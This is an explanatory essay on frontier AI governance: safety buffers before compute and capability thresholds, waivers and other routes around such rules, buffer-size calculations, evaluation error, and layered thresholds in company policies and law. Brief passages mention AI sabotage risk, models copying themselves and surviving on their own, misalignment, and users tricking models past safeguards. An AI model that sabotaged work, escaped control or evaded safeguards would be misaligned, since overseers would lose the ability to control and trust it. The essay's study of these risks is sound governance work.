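# Safety buffers around frontier AI thresholds, and who may waive them

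## Thresholds, buffers and waivers

In AI governance, a safety buffer is a margin that makes protective rules apply to a model before it becomes dangerous. Companies and governments write such rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The rules usually begin at a threshold, above which a developer must test the model, add safeguards, or both. Below the threshold, developers may train and release models largely as they like. A buffer makes the duties start earlier, and a waiver delays them again for one developer for a limited time, so the protection a buffer gives is limited by the rules for waiving it.

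The models that count as "frontier" change over time, which makes the term awkward to legislate for. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act. In a statement published with it, the chairs of the drafting groups wrote that they had only about 5 to 15 providers in mind. They also warned that the Act's fixed numerical threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

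### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

That numerical threshold is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. The total that a developer uses to train a model is the model's training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. To reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", a developer would have to run about 53,000 of those chips at full speed for a week.

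A compute threshold is an amount of training compute at which duties begin. Developers can estimate the total before training starts, because large runs cost so much that they plan them closely. A company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design. But compute is only indirectly connected to danger. Heim and Koessler argue that more compute tends to lower a model's error rate, that lower error tends to bring new abilities, and that new abilities tend to bring more risk. Because each of these relationships is loose, and the overall one between compute and risk is looser still, they would use compute only as a filter to pick out models for closer inspection. The 2024 paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* likewise gives compute no role in defining when a risky activity may go ahead.

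Training compute becomes a less reliable guide to capability every year, because better algorithms get the same ability out of fewer operations. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for this, so that equal values mean roughly equal capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a set of safety commitments from the company that makes the Claude models, defines effective compute as having risen by a factor of K if the new model performs as well as the old one would have with K times the training compute. A developer that uses three times as many operations, with methods three times as efficient, has raised effective compute ninefold. Effective compute has to be inferred from performance on chosen tasks, whereas raw compute can be counted, and Anthropic described the method as an open research question. Work done after the main training run causes a similar problem. Heim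 and Koessler cite estimates that such work can add as much ability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, although in 2024 fine-tuning, a common form of it, usually cost about 1% of the original run.

A capability threshold is a described ability at which a developer must have stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's in 2025 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is much closer to what people fear, but nobody can check for the ability until there is a model to test, and the testers may miss it. Developers have mostly accepted these drawbacks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it compared in *Common Elements of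 Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, explains why they are popular. Ideally, developers would limit risk itself, as aviation regulators do with the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. But AI developers lack the kind of accident data those regulators have, and they can at least test for an ability.

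Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) note in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that some practitioners use "capability threshold" to mean both an ability and the matching safeguards, while others mean the ability alone. The narrower meaning is more useful here because it separates the point at which a system becomes dangerous from the safeguards that someone might ask to postpone. The same survey asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate their agreement with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. They agreed fairly strongly (1.20 on average) that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk. They agreed less strongly (0.68) that compute should be used to pick systems for further scrutiny. Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against that use (−0.17), while everyone else favoured it (0.79).

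### A threshold rule, step by step

Anthropic's 2025 policy is a good example of a complete rule because the company wrote down each stage, although it replaced that version in February 2026.

Anthropic would run its full set of tests once a model had reached four times the effective compute of the last model to go through them, or once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated. Staff were to try to get dangerous help from versions of the model without safety training, because Anthropic assumed that a thief or a skilled misuser could get around that training. They also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. Anthropic hoped to finish all this within about a month.

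Anthropic had to show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. If it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed, even without proof that the model had the dangerous ability. Crossing the threshold brought in the required safeguards, which can include filters against misuse, monitoring, and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then judged whether the safeguards met the standard, and told the board before going ahead. If the safeguards fell short, the company would restrict both release and further training.

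Training a model and releasing it are separate decisions, and a rule can restrict either. In passages collected by METR, OpenAI requires safeguards before release at one level of capability and as early as development at a higher one. The European code covers both decisions. Its signatories identify and analyse the risks, decide whether they are acceptable and, if not, add safeguards and repeat the process. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), that judgment determines whether they develop, release or use the model.

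Newer rules rely less on fixed lists of safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that frontier developers make "a strong argument" for safety at each capability threshold, and leaves open how they do it. This is generally called a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The approach suits a field in which nobody knows what next year's best safeguard will be. It also makes lapses harder to see than a missing item on a fixed list, because a lenient reader can accept a weak argument, and then nobody has to ask for a waiver.

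### Why the rule has to start early

A buffer is a margin before a threshold within which the protective rules already apply. Without one, the developer has no duty to add safeguards until its model has the ability that makes it dangerous. The safeguards may then take months to build, while the model sits on the company's servers, where a thief can take it and employees may be using it. This problem arises even when the test is accurate, and tests can also miss dangerous abilities. Testers can fail to draw out an ability that a determined misuser would find. A model still in training can cross the threshold between two rounds of tests. After release, outsiders can discover better prompts or tools that give a model abilities it lacked when it correctly passed. Tests can also overestimate a model, for example because it saw the questions in training. Those errors cost money and cause delay,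 but discovering a dangerous ability late may do much more harm.

Companies have conceded most of this. The Frontier Model Forum says one reason to set thresholds in advance is that severe risks may take time to address before release. In 2025 Anthropic included what it called headroom in its tests, in case someone modified or stole a model in the following months and pushed it over the threshold. It admitted that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

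An early-warning test is an evaluation designed to give a positive result before a model reaches the capability threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds in 2025 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. To get earlier warning, it tested whether a model could independently carry out a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Once a model could do that, Anthropic would begin testing for the full threshold, and it aimed to have stronger security in place or nearly in place by then. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes company notifications as a way to give regulators time to prepare for incidents as well. A rule-maker can also set a layered buffer, which is a sequence of two or more buffers or thresholds, each with stricter duties than the last.

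The drawback of a buffer is that it also covers models that are not dangerous. Anthropic expected that there might be "a substantial period" when it could not show that its models were near a threshold but could not rule out the danger either. Heim and Koessler would reduce this problem by letting developers drop a precaution once closer tests show that it was unnecessary. This would not be a waiver, because the rule itself would allow the change on the basis of evidence about the model.

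A developer seeking a waiver for a model in the buffer can usually say truthfully that the model is probably not dangerous yet. That is not enough to justify a waiver, because buffers are meant to cover models before they become dangerous. If it were enough, nearly every model in the buffer would qualify for a waiver.

### Six ways to release two weeks early

A waiver permits a named party to depart from a rule for a limited time while the rule stays in force. The waiver authority is the person or body whose consent makes the waiver valid. The authority may require an extra safeguard, called a compensating measure, in return.

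American administrative lawyers have considered this question for longer than AI companies have. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, covers agencies' decisions to excuse someone from a rule in advance, as distinct from decisions not to act after a violation. It uses different terms from those above. ACUS calls the decision a waiver if Congress expressly gave the agency power to excuse people, and an exemption if that power is only implied, though an ACUS draft conceded that there is generally "no bright dividing line" between the two. ACUS would also accept an indefinite duration, provided the agency announces it. Waivers of AI rules should have a time limit, because a permission without an end date is hard to distinguish from a new rule.

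Suppose a rule requires developers to finish a filter against weapons-related requests before they release any model that falls within the buffer. One developer's filter will be ready on 15 March, but the developer wants to release on 1 March because a competitor is about to launch. The 1 March release could happen in six ways.

| Route | What happens | Who decides | Record left | Rule afterwards |
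|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | The waiver authority lets this developer release this model without the filter until 15 March, to vetted customers only | The waiver authority, in advance | A decision with a name, reasons, conditions and an end date | Unchanged; it binds this developer again from 15 March and bound everyone else throughout |
| Exemption (a standing provision that the rule does not cover a class of actors or uses) | The rule already leaves out "research previews", and the developer launches one | The rule-maker, long before | A clause in the rule, perhaps nothing about this release | Unchanged, with the same gap for every later preview |
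| Amendment (a change to the rule itself) | "Before release" becomes "within 14 days of release" | The rule-maker | A new version of the text | A weaker rule for every later case |
| Reinterpretation | "Release" now means release to the general public, so a launch to business customers does not count | Whoever has the last word on the wording | A memo, or nothing | The same words with a narrower meaning |
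| Non-enforcement | The developer releases, and the regulator notices and lets it pass | The developer, then the regulator | A closed file, if that | Unchanged on paper; other developers have to guess whether it still binds |
| Breach | The developer releases and tells nobody | The developer alone | Whatever logs or whistleblowers preserve | Unchanged, and the developer is open to penalties |

The filter is missing for the same two weeks in every row. An amendment is at least made publicly, though it outlasts the emergency that prompted it. Reinterpretation is probably the most worrying route because it takes little effort, it may leave no trace, and the next developer can use the same reading without asking anyone.

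The differences between the rows also blur with repetition. A regulator that overlooks every two-week lapse has in effect created an exemption. A waiver authority that keeps granting the same waiver is gradually amending the rule, and the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advises agencies in that position to consider revising the regulation.

Substitution is the hardest case to classify. If limiting the launch to vetted customers protects the public exactly as well as the filter would, the developer could be said either to have obtained a waiver or to have complied by other means. Anthropic treated substitution as compliance in 2025, when it allowed its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer to approve interim measures that gave "the same level of assurance" as the required ones but were faster or simpler to put in place. ACUS puts much the same arrangement under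 waivers and exemptions, recommending that agencies consider a way for companies to apply by showing that their conduct achieves the rule's purpose. On the definition above, a substitute needs a waiver only if it protects the public less well than the required measure. The classification therefore depends on who judges the substitute, and a developer that judges its own effectively has the power to grant itself a waiver.

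### Whose margin, whose consent

The competitor in the invented case lets the developer make a marginal-risk argument, which is that its model adds little danger because other developers' models already pose the same danger. Developers can readily make such arguments under plural commercial governance, in which several private companies control frontier AI, rather than one firm or one state project. There may also be several private regulators, which are non-state bodies that a government authorises to set or check safety rules for the developers that join them.

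Designing a safety buffer means deciding how wide it should be, how many layers it should have and which tests it should be based on. Someone must also have the authority to suspend it, and the candidates are the developer itself, a government, an international board and a private regulator. These two questions have to be settled together, because a wider buffer catches more harmless models, and each harmless model caught gives its developer a reason to ask for a waiver.

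## How large a buffer must be

A buffer is large enough if a developer whose model has just passed its tests would still have time to discover a mistake and put safeguards in place before the model became dangerous. Anthropic once set the buffer at six times effective compute. A year later, it replaced that figure with a rule about what to do when in doubt, which is easier to follow but harder for outsiders to check.

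### What a buffer has to cover

The most obvious source of error is growth in capabilities between tests. A full round of tests is slow, so developers run one every few months at most. If a model is well below a threshold in March, its successor may be above it by July. Capabilities also grow in jumps. As Anthropic (2023) noted in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, developers train models in discrete sizes, and a half-trained model is awkward to test because it has not yet had the fine-tuning that brings out its abilities.

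Testers can also fail to draw out everything a model can do, which evaluators call under-elicitation. For example, a model with safety training may refuse a weapons question that it could have answered, so its score understates what it knows. Under-elicitation biases results in one direction, making models look safer than they are. To counter this, Anthropic wanted its testers to use the best fine-tuning, prompts and tools they knew of. It counted an ability as present if further work costing less than 1% of the original training could bring it out. It conceded, however, that nobody could put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do.

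Improvements made to a model after testing have the same effect. Heim and Koessler cite other researchers' estimates of these gains, which at the low end are equivalent to using five times more training compute. Even a gain of that size would use up most of a sixfold buffer, unless the testers had already applied the same techniques.

A buffer must also allow for chance, because test sets are often small. Anthropic's placeholder test for autonomous abilities in 2023 had five tasks, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and the result counted as a warning if the model passed at least half the tasks, which means three of the five. A model that succeeds on 10% of its tries at every task, a rate that Anthropic thought developers could easily improve on, would pass any given task about 65% of the time. If the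 tasks are independent, it would pass three or more about 77% of the time, so nearly one round of testing in four would miss it by chance. Anthropic expected to replace these tasks, but any test with a handful of long, expensive tasks will have this problem.

A buffer must also allow time to build safeguards, which may require the most room of all. In September 2023 Anthropic was preparing ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a package of misuse filters and protection against theft by non-state attackers. According to Anthropic's (2026) log of policy changes, the company was still developing the filters in October 2024. It first activated the package in May 2025, twenty months after announcing it. For the next level up, Anthropic guessed that adequate security would take "multiple years of advance planning".

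### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months regardless of compute growth, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to design the tests to come out positive with a sixfold margin to spare.

Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the tests should come out positive at 100 units. A model tested at 99 units passes, and the next test comes after a fourfold increase, at 396 units. That test is positive, and the model's effective compute would still have to grow by a factor of about 1.5 for the model to become dangerous. The buffer was larger than the test interval so that training could continue during testing.

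If a test came out positive and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If it found that the tests had been too cautious, with a margin of more than sixfold, it would write new tests and amend the policy before resuming. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, staff would lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them. If the company discovered under-elicitation in a model already on sale, it planned to stop selling the model to new customers, but it expected that the buffer would usually make a full withdrawal unnecessary.

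The multiple was hard to connect to an actual test. Anthropic said it had chosen the 50% pass mark on the autonomy test to implement the buffer, but it gave no calculation showing that this mark left a sixfold margin. Such a calculation would require knowing how the score rises with effective compute, for abilities that no model had yet shown.

When Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year in October 2024, it acknowledged that its tests in one domain "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". Its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation methods, such as taking the best of several answers or letting the model write out its reasoning first. The company judged that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and that none of the lapses had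 posed more than a minimal risk to safety. That judgment is plausible if its models were far from the thresholds, but the company was now estimating that distance informally, when the sixfold buffer was supposed to establish it.

Version 2.0 of the policy, which took effect the same day, no longer specified the size of the buffer. Anthropic's changelog calls a precise buffer "still an aspirational goal" for which the science of evaluations was not mature enough. Testers instead had to match the effort that likely adversaries would make, and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would raise the scores. The policy kept the fourfold test interval, which limited how much a model could grow between full rounds of tests. It extended the calendar interval from three months to six because the shorter schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing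 and better methods.

Dropping the sixfold margin was probably more honest than keeping a number that nobody could measure. But it left outsiders with less to hold the company to, because they could no longer ask for evidence of that margin.

### How long a margin lasts

Anyone who has to schedule the building of safeguards needs to know a margin in months. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by g^T in T years, and a margin of m runs out when g^T equals m. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

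T = ln(m) / ln(g)

A footnote in Anthropic's July 2026 policy gives a convenient value for g. In its hypothetical example, each year developers use three times more compute and algorithms become three times more efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Anthropic uses the example to explain what it would mean for the rate of progress to double. Two years of growth would take place in one, so effective compute would rise 81-fold.

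At ninefold annual growth, a sixfold margin lasts ln(6)/ln(9) = 0.82 years, or 9.8 months. A fourfold increase, the full interval between tests, takes 7.6 months. A developer that narrowly passes one test and waits that long for the next therefore has 2.2 months of margin left when it discovers the problem.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to grow fourfold (test interval) | Time to grow sixfold (buffer) | Time left after a test at the end of the interval |
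|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15.1 months | 19.6 months | 4.4 months |
| 9 times | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | 2.2 months |
| 81 times | 3.8 months | 4.9 months | 1.1 months |

Doubling the rate of progress halves every duration, because ln(81) is twice ln(9). In 2025 Anthropic hoped to finish a round of tests in about a month. At the doubled pace, a month of testing would take up nearly all of the remaining time and leave too little to build anything.

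Calendar tests improve these figures. At ninefold growth, a three-month rule brings the next test forward and leaves 6.8 of the 9.8 months, while a six-month rule leaves 3.8. Anthropic also suggested in 2023 that higher levels of risk might call for tests at every twofold increase, which would leave 6.0 months. A developer that kept the fourfold interval would have to widen its buffer from sixfold to twelvefold to get the same time, and would catch many more harmless models. More frequent testing looks better than a wider buffer, provided that testers can keep up without becoming less thorough. Anthropic's experience in 2024 raises some doubt about whether they can.

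The same formula, rearranged as m = g^T, gives the margin needed for a known lead time. At ninefold growth a year, the twenty months between Anthropic's announcement of ASL-3 and its first use require a margin of about 39 times, and two years require 81 times. A test that came out positive so early would catch almost every frontier model and give little information about any of them. Developers therefore have to start work on the slowest safeguards based on a forecast, long before any worrying test result.

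These are averages, and a single training run can use up a margin faster. If a run proceeds at constant speed, its total compute grows 1.5-fold in the final third, which is one month of a three-month run. The table gives 2.2 months for the same increase.

No one knows the growth rate precisely, either. METR tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, whereas its previous set of tasks had given 109 days, so growth was roughly 17-fold or 10-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the update, put growth before 2024 at about threefold a year and predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Time horizons are not effective compute, so these rates cannot go into the table. But a sixfold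 margin in time horizon would have lasted about 20 months at the pre-2024 pace, and eight or nine months at the pace since then. Even specialists misjudge the speed. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR employee reported that forecasts made on 14 January about software engineering felt much too conservative by the following month.

### How wide the measurement error is

A buffer has to be wider than the error in the score, and that error has become very large for the most capable models. When METR changed its set of tasks, its estimates for the same models shifted. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%.

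METR first estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It attributed the high upper bound to a shortage of long tasks and said it would be surprised if the true figure exceeded 20 hours. Anthropic's early-warning test for automated research covered software tasks that take two to eight hours. The interval started just below that range and ended far above it, so the measurement alone could not show whether the model had reached the warning level.

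In 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and the uncertainty interval for its time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top is about 6.5 times the bottom, which equals about eight months of growth if horizons double every 89 days. Time horizons and effective compute are only loosely comparable, but the uncertainty about this model's time horizon was about as large as Anthropic's old buffer, which was set in effective compute.

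A confidence interval also leaves out errors that come from how evaluators count success. METR scored OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under three different rules in June 2026 and did not consider the resulting figures robust. It does not seem to have published a time horizon since for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer flagship. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a blog post from September 2026, attempted an estimate for a narrower ability, answering without first writing out any reasoning. The first result was 150 minutes, but Astra had reached the ceiling on ten of the shorter benchmarks and there were too few long ones. Adding ten hypothetical benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would fail them all, cut the estimate to about 19 minutes, about an eighth of the first result.

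Another blog post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, criticizes METR's chart for cutting off the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, where the uncertainty was greatest. A safety buffer depends on that upper end. The post also notes that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the models came out 15 months apart and the later one was obviously better. Evaluators can often rank models correctly even when their intervals overlap, because models that face many of the same tasks share some of the error. But the shared error does not cancel out when a developer compares one model with a fixed threshold.

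Time horizons mostly measure software work and provide little evidence about other areas, such as biological weapons. They are useful here because METR publishes its error bars, and there is no obvious reason to think tests of more secretive subjects are more precise.

### When nobody can rule the danger out

A developer that cannot measure how far a model is from a threshold can still decide how to treat doubtful cases. From October 2024 until the 2026 rewrite of its policy, Anthropic treated a model as having crossed a threshold unless staff could show otherwise. Such a rule works as a buffer that widens when tests are poor and narrows when they improve, which gives the developer a reason to test well. Anthropic also required a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need the next level of safeguards. Without that check, a developer unsure about one threshold could miss that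 the model had crossed another.

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 on these grounds in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. Two months later, OpenAI similarly rated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates a computer for its user, "High" in biology and chemistry and switched on the matching safeguards. OpenAI defined that level as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it did not have definitive evidence that the system could do this.

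Both companies could act on their doubts because they had the safeguards ready. A precautionary rule replaces the number in a buffer, but companies still need to start building safeguards early because the rule does not shorten the time this takes.

It also leaves open how much doubt is enough. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Rather than rely on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Crossing the threshold would have required a written case about such risks, among other things, so publishing the report came close to treating the model as having crossed. But Anthropic kept its formal finding that the model was below the threshold, and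 outsiders could not tell how much more doubt would have changed it.

Statistics can help developers set the size of a buffer more exactly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to compare a measured effect with a threshold. A developer can check whether the average effect is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of the confidence interval is.

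A threshold might, for example, allow a model to raise novices' success rate at a dangerous laboratory task by at most 20 percentage points. In a trial with 40 people in each group, 30% succeed with the model and 20% without it. The average effect is 10 points, well under the limit, but the 95% interval runs from about −9 to 29 points, so the developer cannot rule out an effect above 20. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval shrinks to between 4 and 16 points, and the model passes. Raman and colleagues recommend a larger sample whenever the interval overlaps the threshold. A developer can therefore justify a narrower buffer by collecting better evidence.

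Raman and colleagues would also move the threshold itself. They propose setting the limit for intolerable risk at about the point where a model brings a "substantial" increase in risk, meaning more than a detectable one. That leaves some room before the increase becomes "severe". As an example, they suggest halfway to the ability of a human expert. Their reasons include test error, but also that virtually all safeguards were unreliable when they wrote. Users could trick a model into ignoring its safeguards or remove them by fine-tuning. A developer also cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them.

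The case for an early limit is strong for openly published models, but "halfway to expert" is hard to apply. Half of an expert's score on a written test and half of an expert's success rate in a laboratory may represent very different levels of danger. A margin built into the threshold is also easy to forget. Someone who inherits a limit set at "substantial" may assume that serious harm begins there, and may then add a second margin or give up the first.

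### The price of false alarms

All of these precautions will sometimes catch a harmless model. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, required ASL-3 for models with early signs that they could copy themselves and survive on their own. By October 2024, Anthropic had concluded that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, would not call for ASL-3, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. If a model had reached that level a year earlier, before the safeguards were ready, the company would have had to interrupt training because of a danger it later discounted.

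Buffers burden users as well as developers. Filters against weapons-related requests can block biologists with legitimate questions, and a delayed model helps no one until it is released. Some of this burden is avoidable. Anthropic's current safeguards, for instance, exempt trusted users from the filters.

Defenders of wide buffers reply that leaving a dangerous model without safeguards is a much worse mistake than applying safeguards a model doesn't need. Let C be the cost of unneeded safeguards, H the expected net harm if a dangerous model goes without safeguards, and p the probability that the model is dangerous. Precaution is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/(C + H). If H is 99 times C, precaution is better whenever the chance of danger is above 1%.

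The reply is sound, but less sweeping than it first appears, because H is the damage from a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that releasing a dangerous model without the safeguards would cause it. Anthropic had in mind disasters with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the damage would be $200 billion and the chance is 5%, H is $10 billion. If the safeguards and the delay cost $1 billion, precaution is worthwhile only when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 9%. All of these numbers are invented, and a developer that wanted to release could choose others. Still, the example illustrates that the width of a reasonable buffer depends on the cost of the safeguards. A developer can apply a cheap filter very early, but needs better evidence to halt training.

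The reply also relies on false alarms being temporary. A company can remove a filter once closer tests clear the model, but it cannot recover stolen weights. If the tests never become good enough to clear a model, the precaution becomes a permanent burden unless the developer finds someone who can lift it.

### The European margin

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies that have signed it to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, but it does not give a number. The margin must be "appropriate" for the risk and allow for abilities the model gains after the assessment, under-elicitation, and the possibility that someone will circumvent or disable the safeguards. Anthropic's sixfold buffer concerned only the distance between a model and a threshold, so it made no allowance for failing safeguards.

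The Code also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments as a factor to consider. This could become a practical way to size a margin. A company whose last few capability forecasts were all too low by a factor of two would have good grounds for doubling its margin. A regulator could compare each company's forecasts with what happened over several generations of models.

Signatories to the Code must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far, as a range of dates or a probability distribution. This is nearly the same quantity as T in the formula above. A margin in months is probably more useful to a regulator than a multiple of effective compute, because it can be compared with the months needed to build safeguards. If risks are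 acceptable now but will foreseeably stop being so soon, the company must take measures to keep them acceptable before it proceeds.

Before placing a model on the market, the company reports the details of its margin to the European Commission's AI Office. It has to justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. One company might set a margin of two months and another twelve, and both could comply if their reasons were good. This flexibility makes sense because the risks differ so much and the science is young. It also lets a company in a hurry shorten its margin from one model to the next by writing a new justification, without asking anyone for a waiver.

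## Stacking several thresholds

A single threshold set early enough to leave time for building safeguards would burden many harmless models. No company would stop training two years before a danger arrives, but it might well agree to run extra tests. Designers therefore set several thresholds in sequence, with light duties at the first and heavy ones at the last. A typical sequence starts with a trigger that is cheap to check, such as an amount of training compute or a score on an automated test. Models that reach it go through slower and more expensive tests. If the results are worrying, the developer must add safeguards, and if it cannot add them in time, it must stop.

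The order follows from the break-even rule for false alarms, p > C/(C + H). In the earlier example, with an expected harm of $10 billion, safeguards costing $1 billion were worthwhile above a 9% chance of danger. Extra tests costing $10 million would be worthwhile above 0.1%, and a halt costing $10 billion only above 50%. These invented figures overstate the value of testing, because a test prevents harm only if the developer acts on the result.

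### Layers in company policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it opens up a kind of route with no ready precedent. In biology, for example, helping novices is enough for High, while Critical includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

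The High level mainly restricts deployment. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model, though it also needs security controls during development. At the Critical level, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not the company plans a release. In April 2025 OpenAI had not specified what those safeguards would be, so its rule was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had.

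OpenAI first runs automated tests to find out which level a model has reached. Each test has a score, set in advance, that would suggest the model has crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, reviews the results. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for "deep dives" such as laboratory studies and assessments by outside experts. If the model stays below the set scores, the group may recommend no further action.

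OpenAI had to apply the top level in August 2026, when it determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response, which required a separate decision about each piece of work. Some training and testing of Astra continued because it met new, stricter security requirements, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Whether this response satisfied the 2025 wording depends on whether the new requirements count as the missing Critical standard, and OpenAI did not describe them that way.

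The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the High level for cybersecurity as vague and the Critical level as extremely high. If that is right, models could become much more dangerous between the two levels without triggering any new duty.

Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint for autonomous abilities triggers further testing but no safeguards. A false alarm therefore leads only to extra testing, but a model past the checkpoint has no extra protection until it fails a later test. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic says that for automated research it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that trigger less demanding versions of the final safeguards.

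Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) has more steps. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Before first releasing a new frontier model, the company runs "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close the model is to each level. It also defines alert thresholds, meant to signal when a model might reach one of these levels before the next full assessment. Like Anthropic's sixfold margin, this ties the buffer to the interval between tests, but the framework doesn't specify the buffer's size as a number. If progress speeds up and the buffer becomes too small, Google DeepMind may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds.

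Later versions of the same model get less intensive checks, based on features such as size and scores on general benchmarks. A new version gets another full assessment only if it has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the earlier case for accepting the model's risks.

After an alert, staff assess how close the model is to the Critical level and draw up a response plan, so safeguards do not follow automatically. If they judge that the model is still far from that level and the risks are acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This is reasonable when a test has proved too sensitive, but it also lets a company raise the threshold just after a model has reached it. Such a change is an amendment, so it needs no waiver. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from 2024, contained a similar choice. If a model reached the test thresholds before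 safeguards were ready, the company would hold back deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests.

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels below its Critical ones, for risks that are significant but less than severe. So far these cover weapons of mass destruction, and AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). A model that reaches a Critical level needs a safety case for its release, whereas one at a Tracked level needs only an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards.

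Few companies have written down a complete sequence. In December 2025 METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve company policies and conditions for halting development in eight, but only six policies contained both. The levels are also hard to compare across companies. In excerpts that METR collected, Microsoft rates a model Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers to a low-skilled person making a known weapon of mass destruction. OpenAI rates help for novices with known biological and chemical threats as High, one level below Critical. A law that required developers to stop at "Critical" would therefore stop Microsoft and OpenAI at different levels of capability.

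### Compute layers in law

California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's 10²⁵, and counts fine-tuning toward the total. A developer that operates in both places has to treat the two thresholds as a sequence, although the legislatures did not design them that way.

The higher figure came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, this was the first compute threshold in force anywhere, and President Trump later revoked it. For a time, the choice between the two figures determined whether the rules covered any model at all. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) listed some of the largest models of its day, relying partly on outsiders' estimates, and found that all of them were above the European figure but below the American one.

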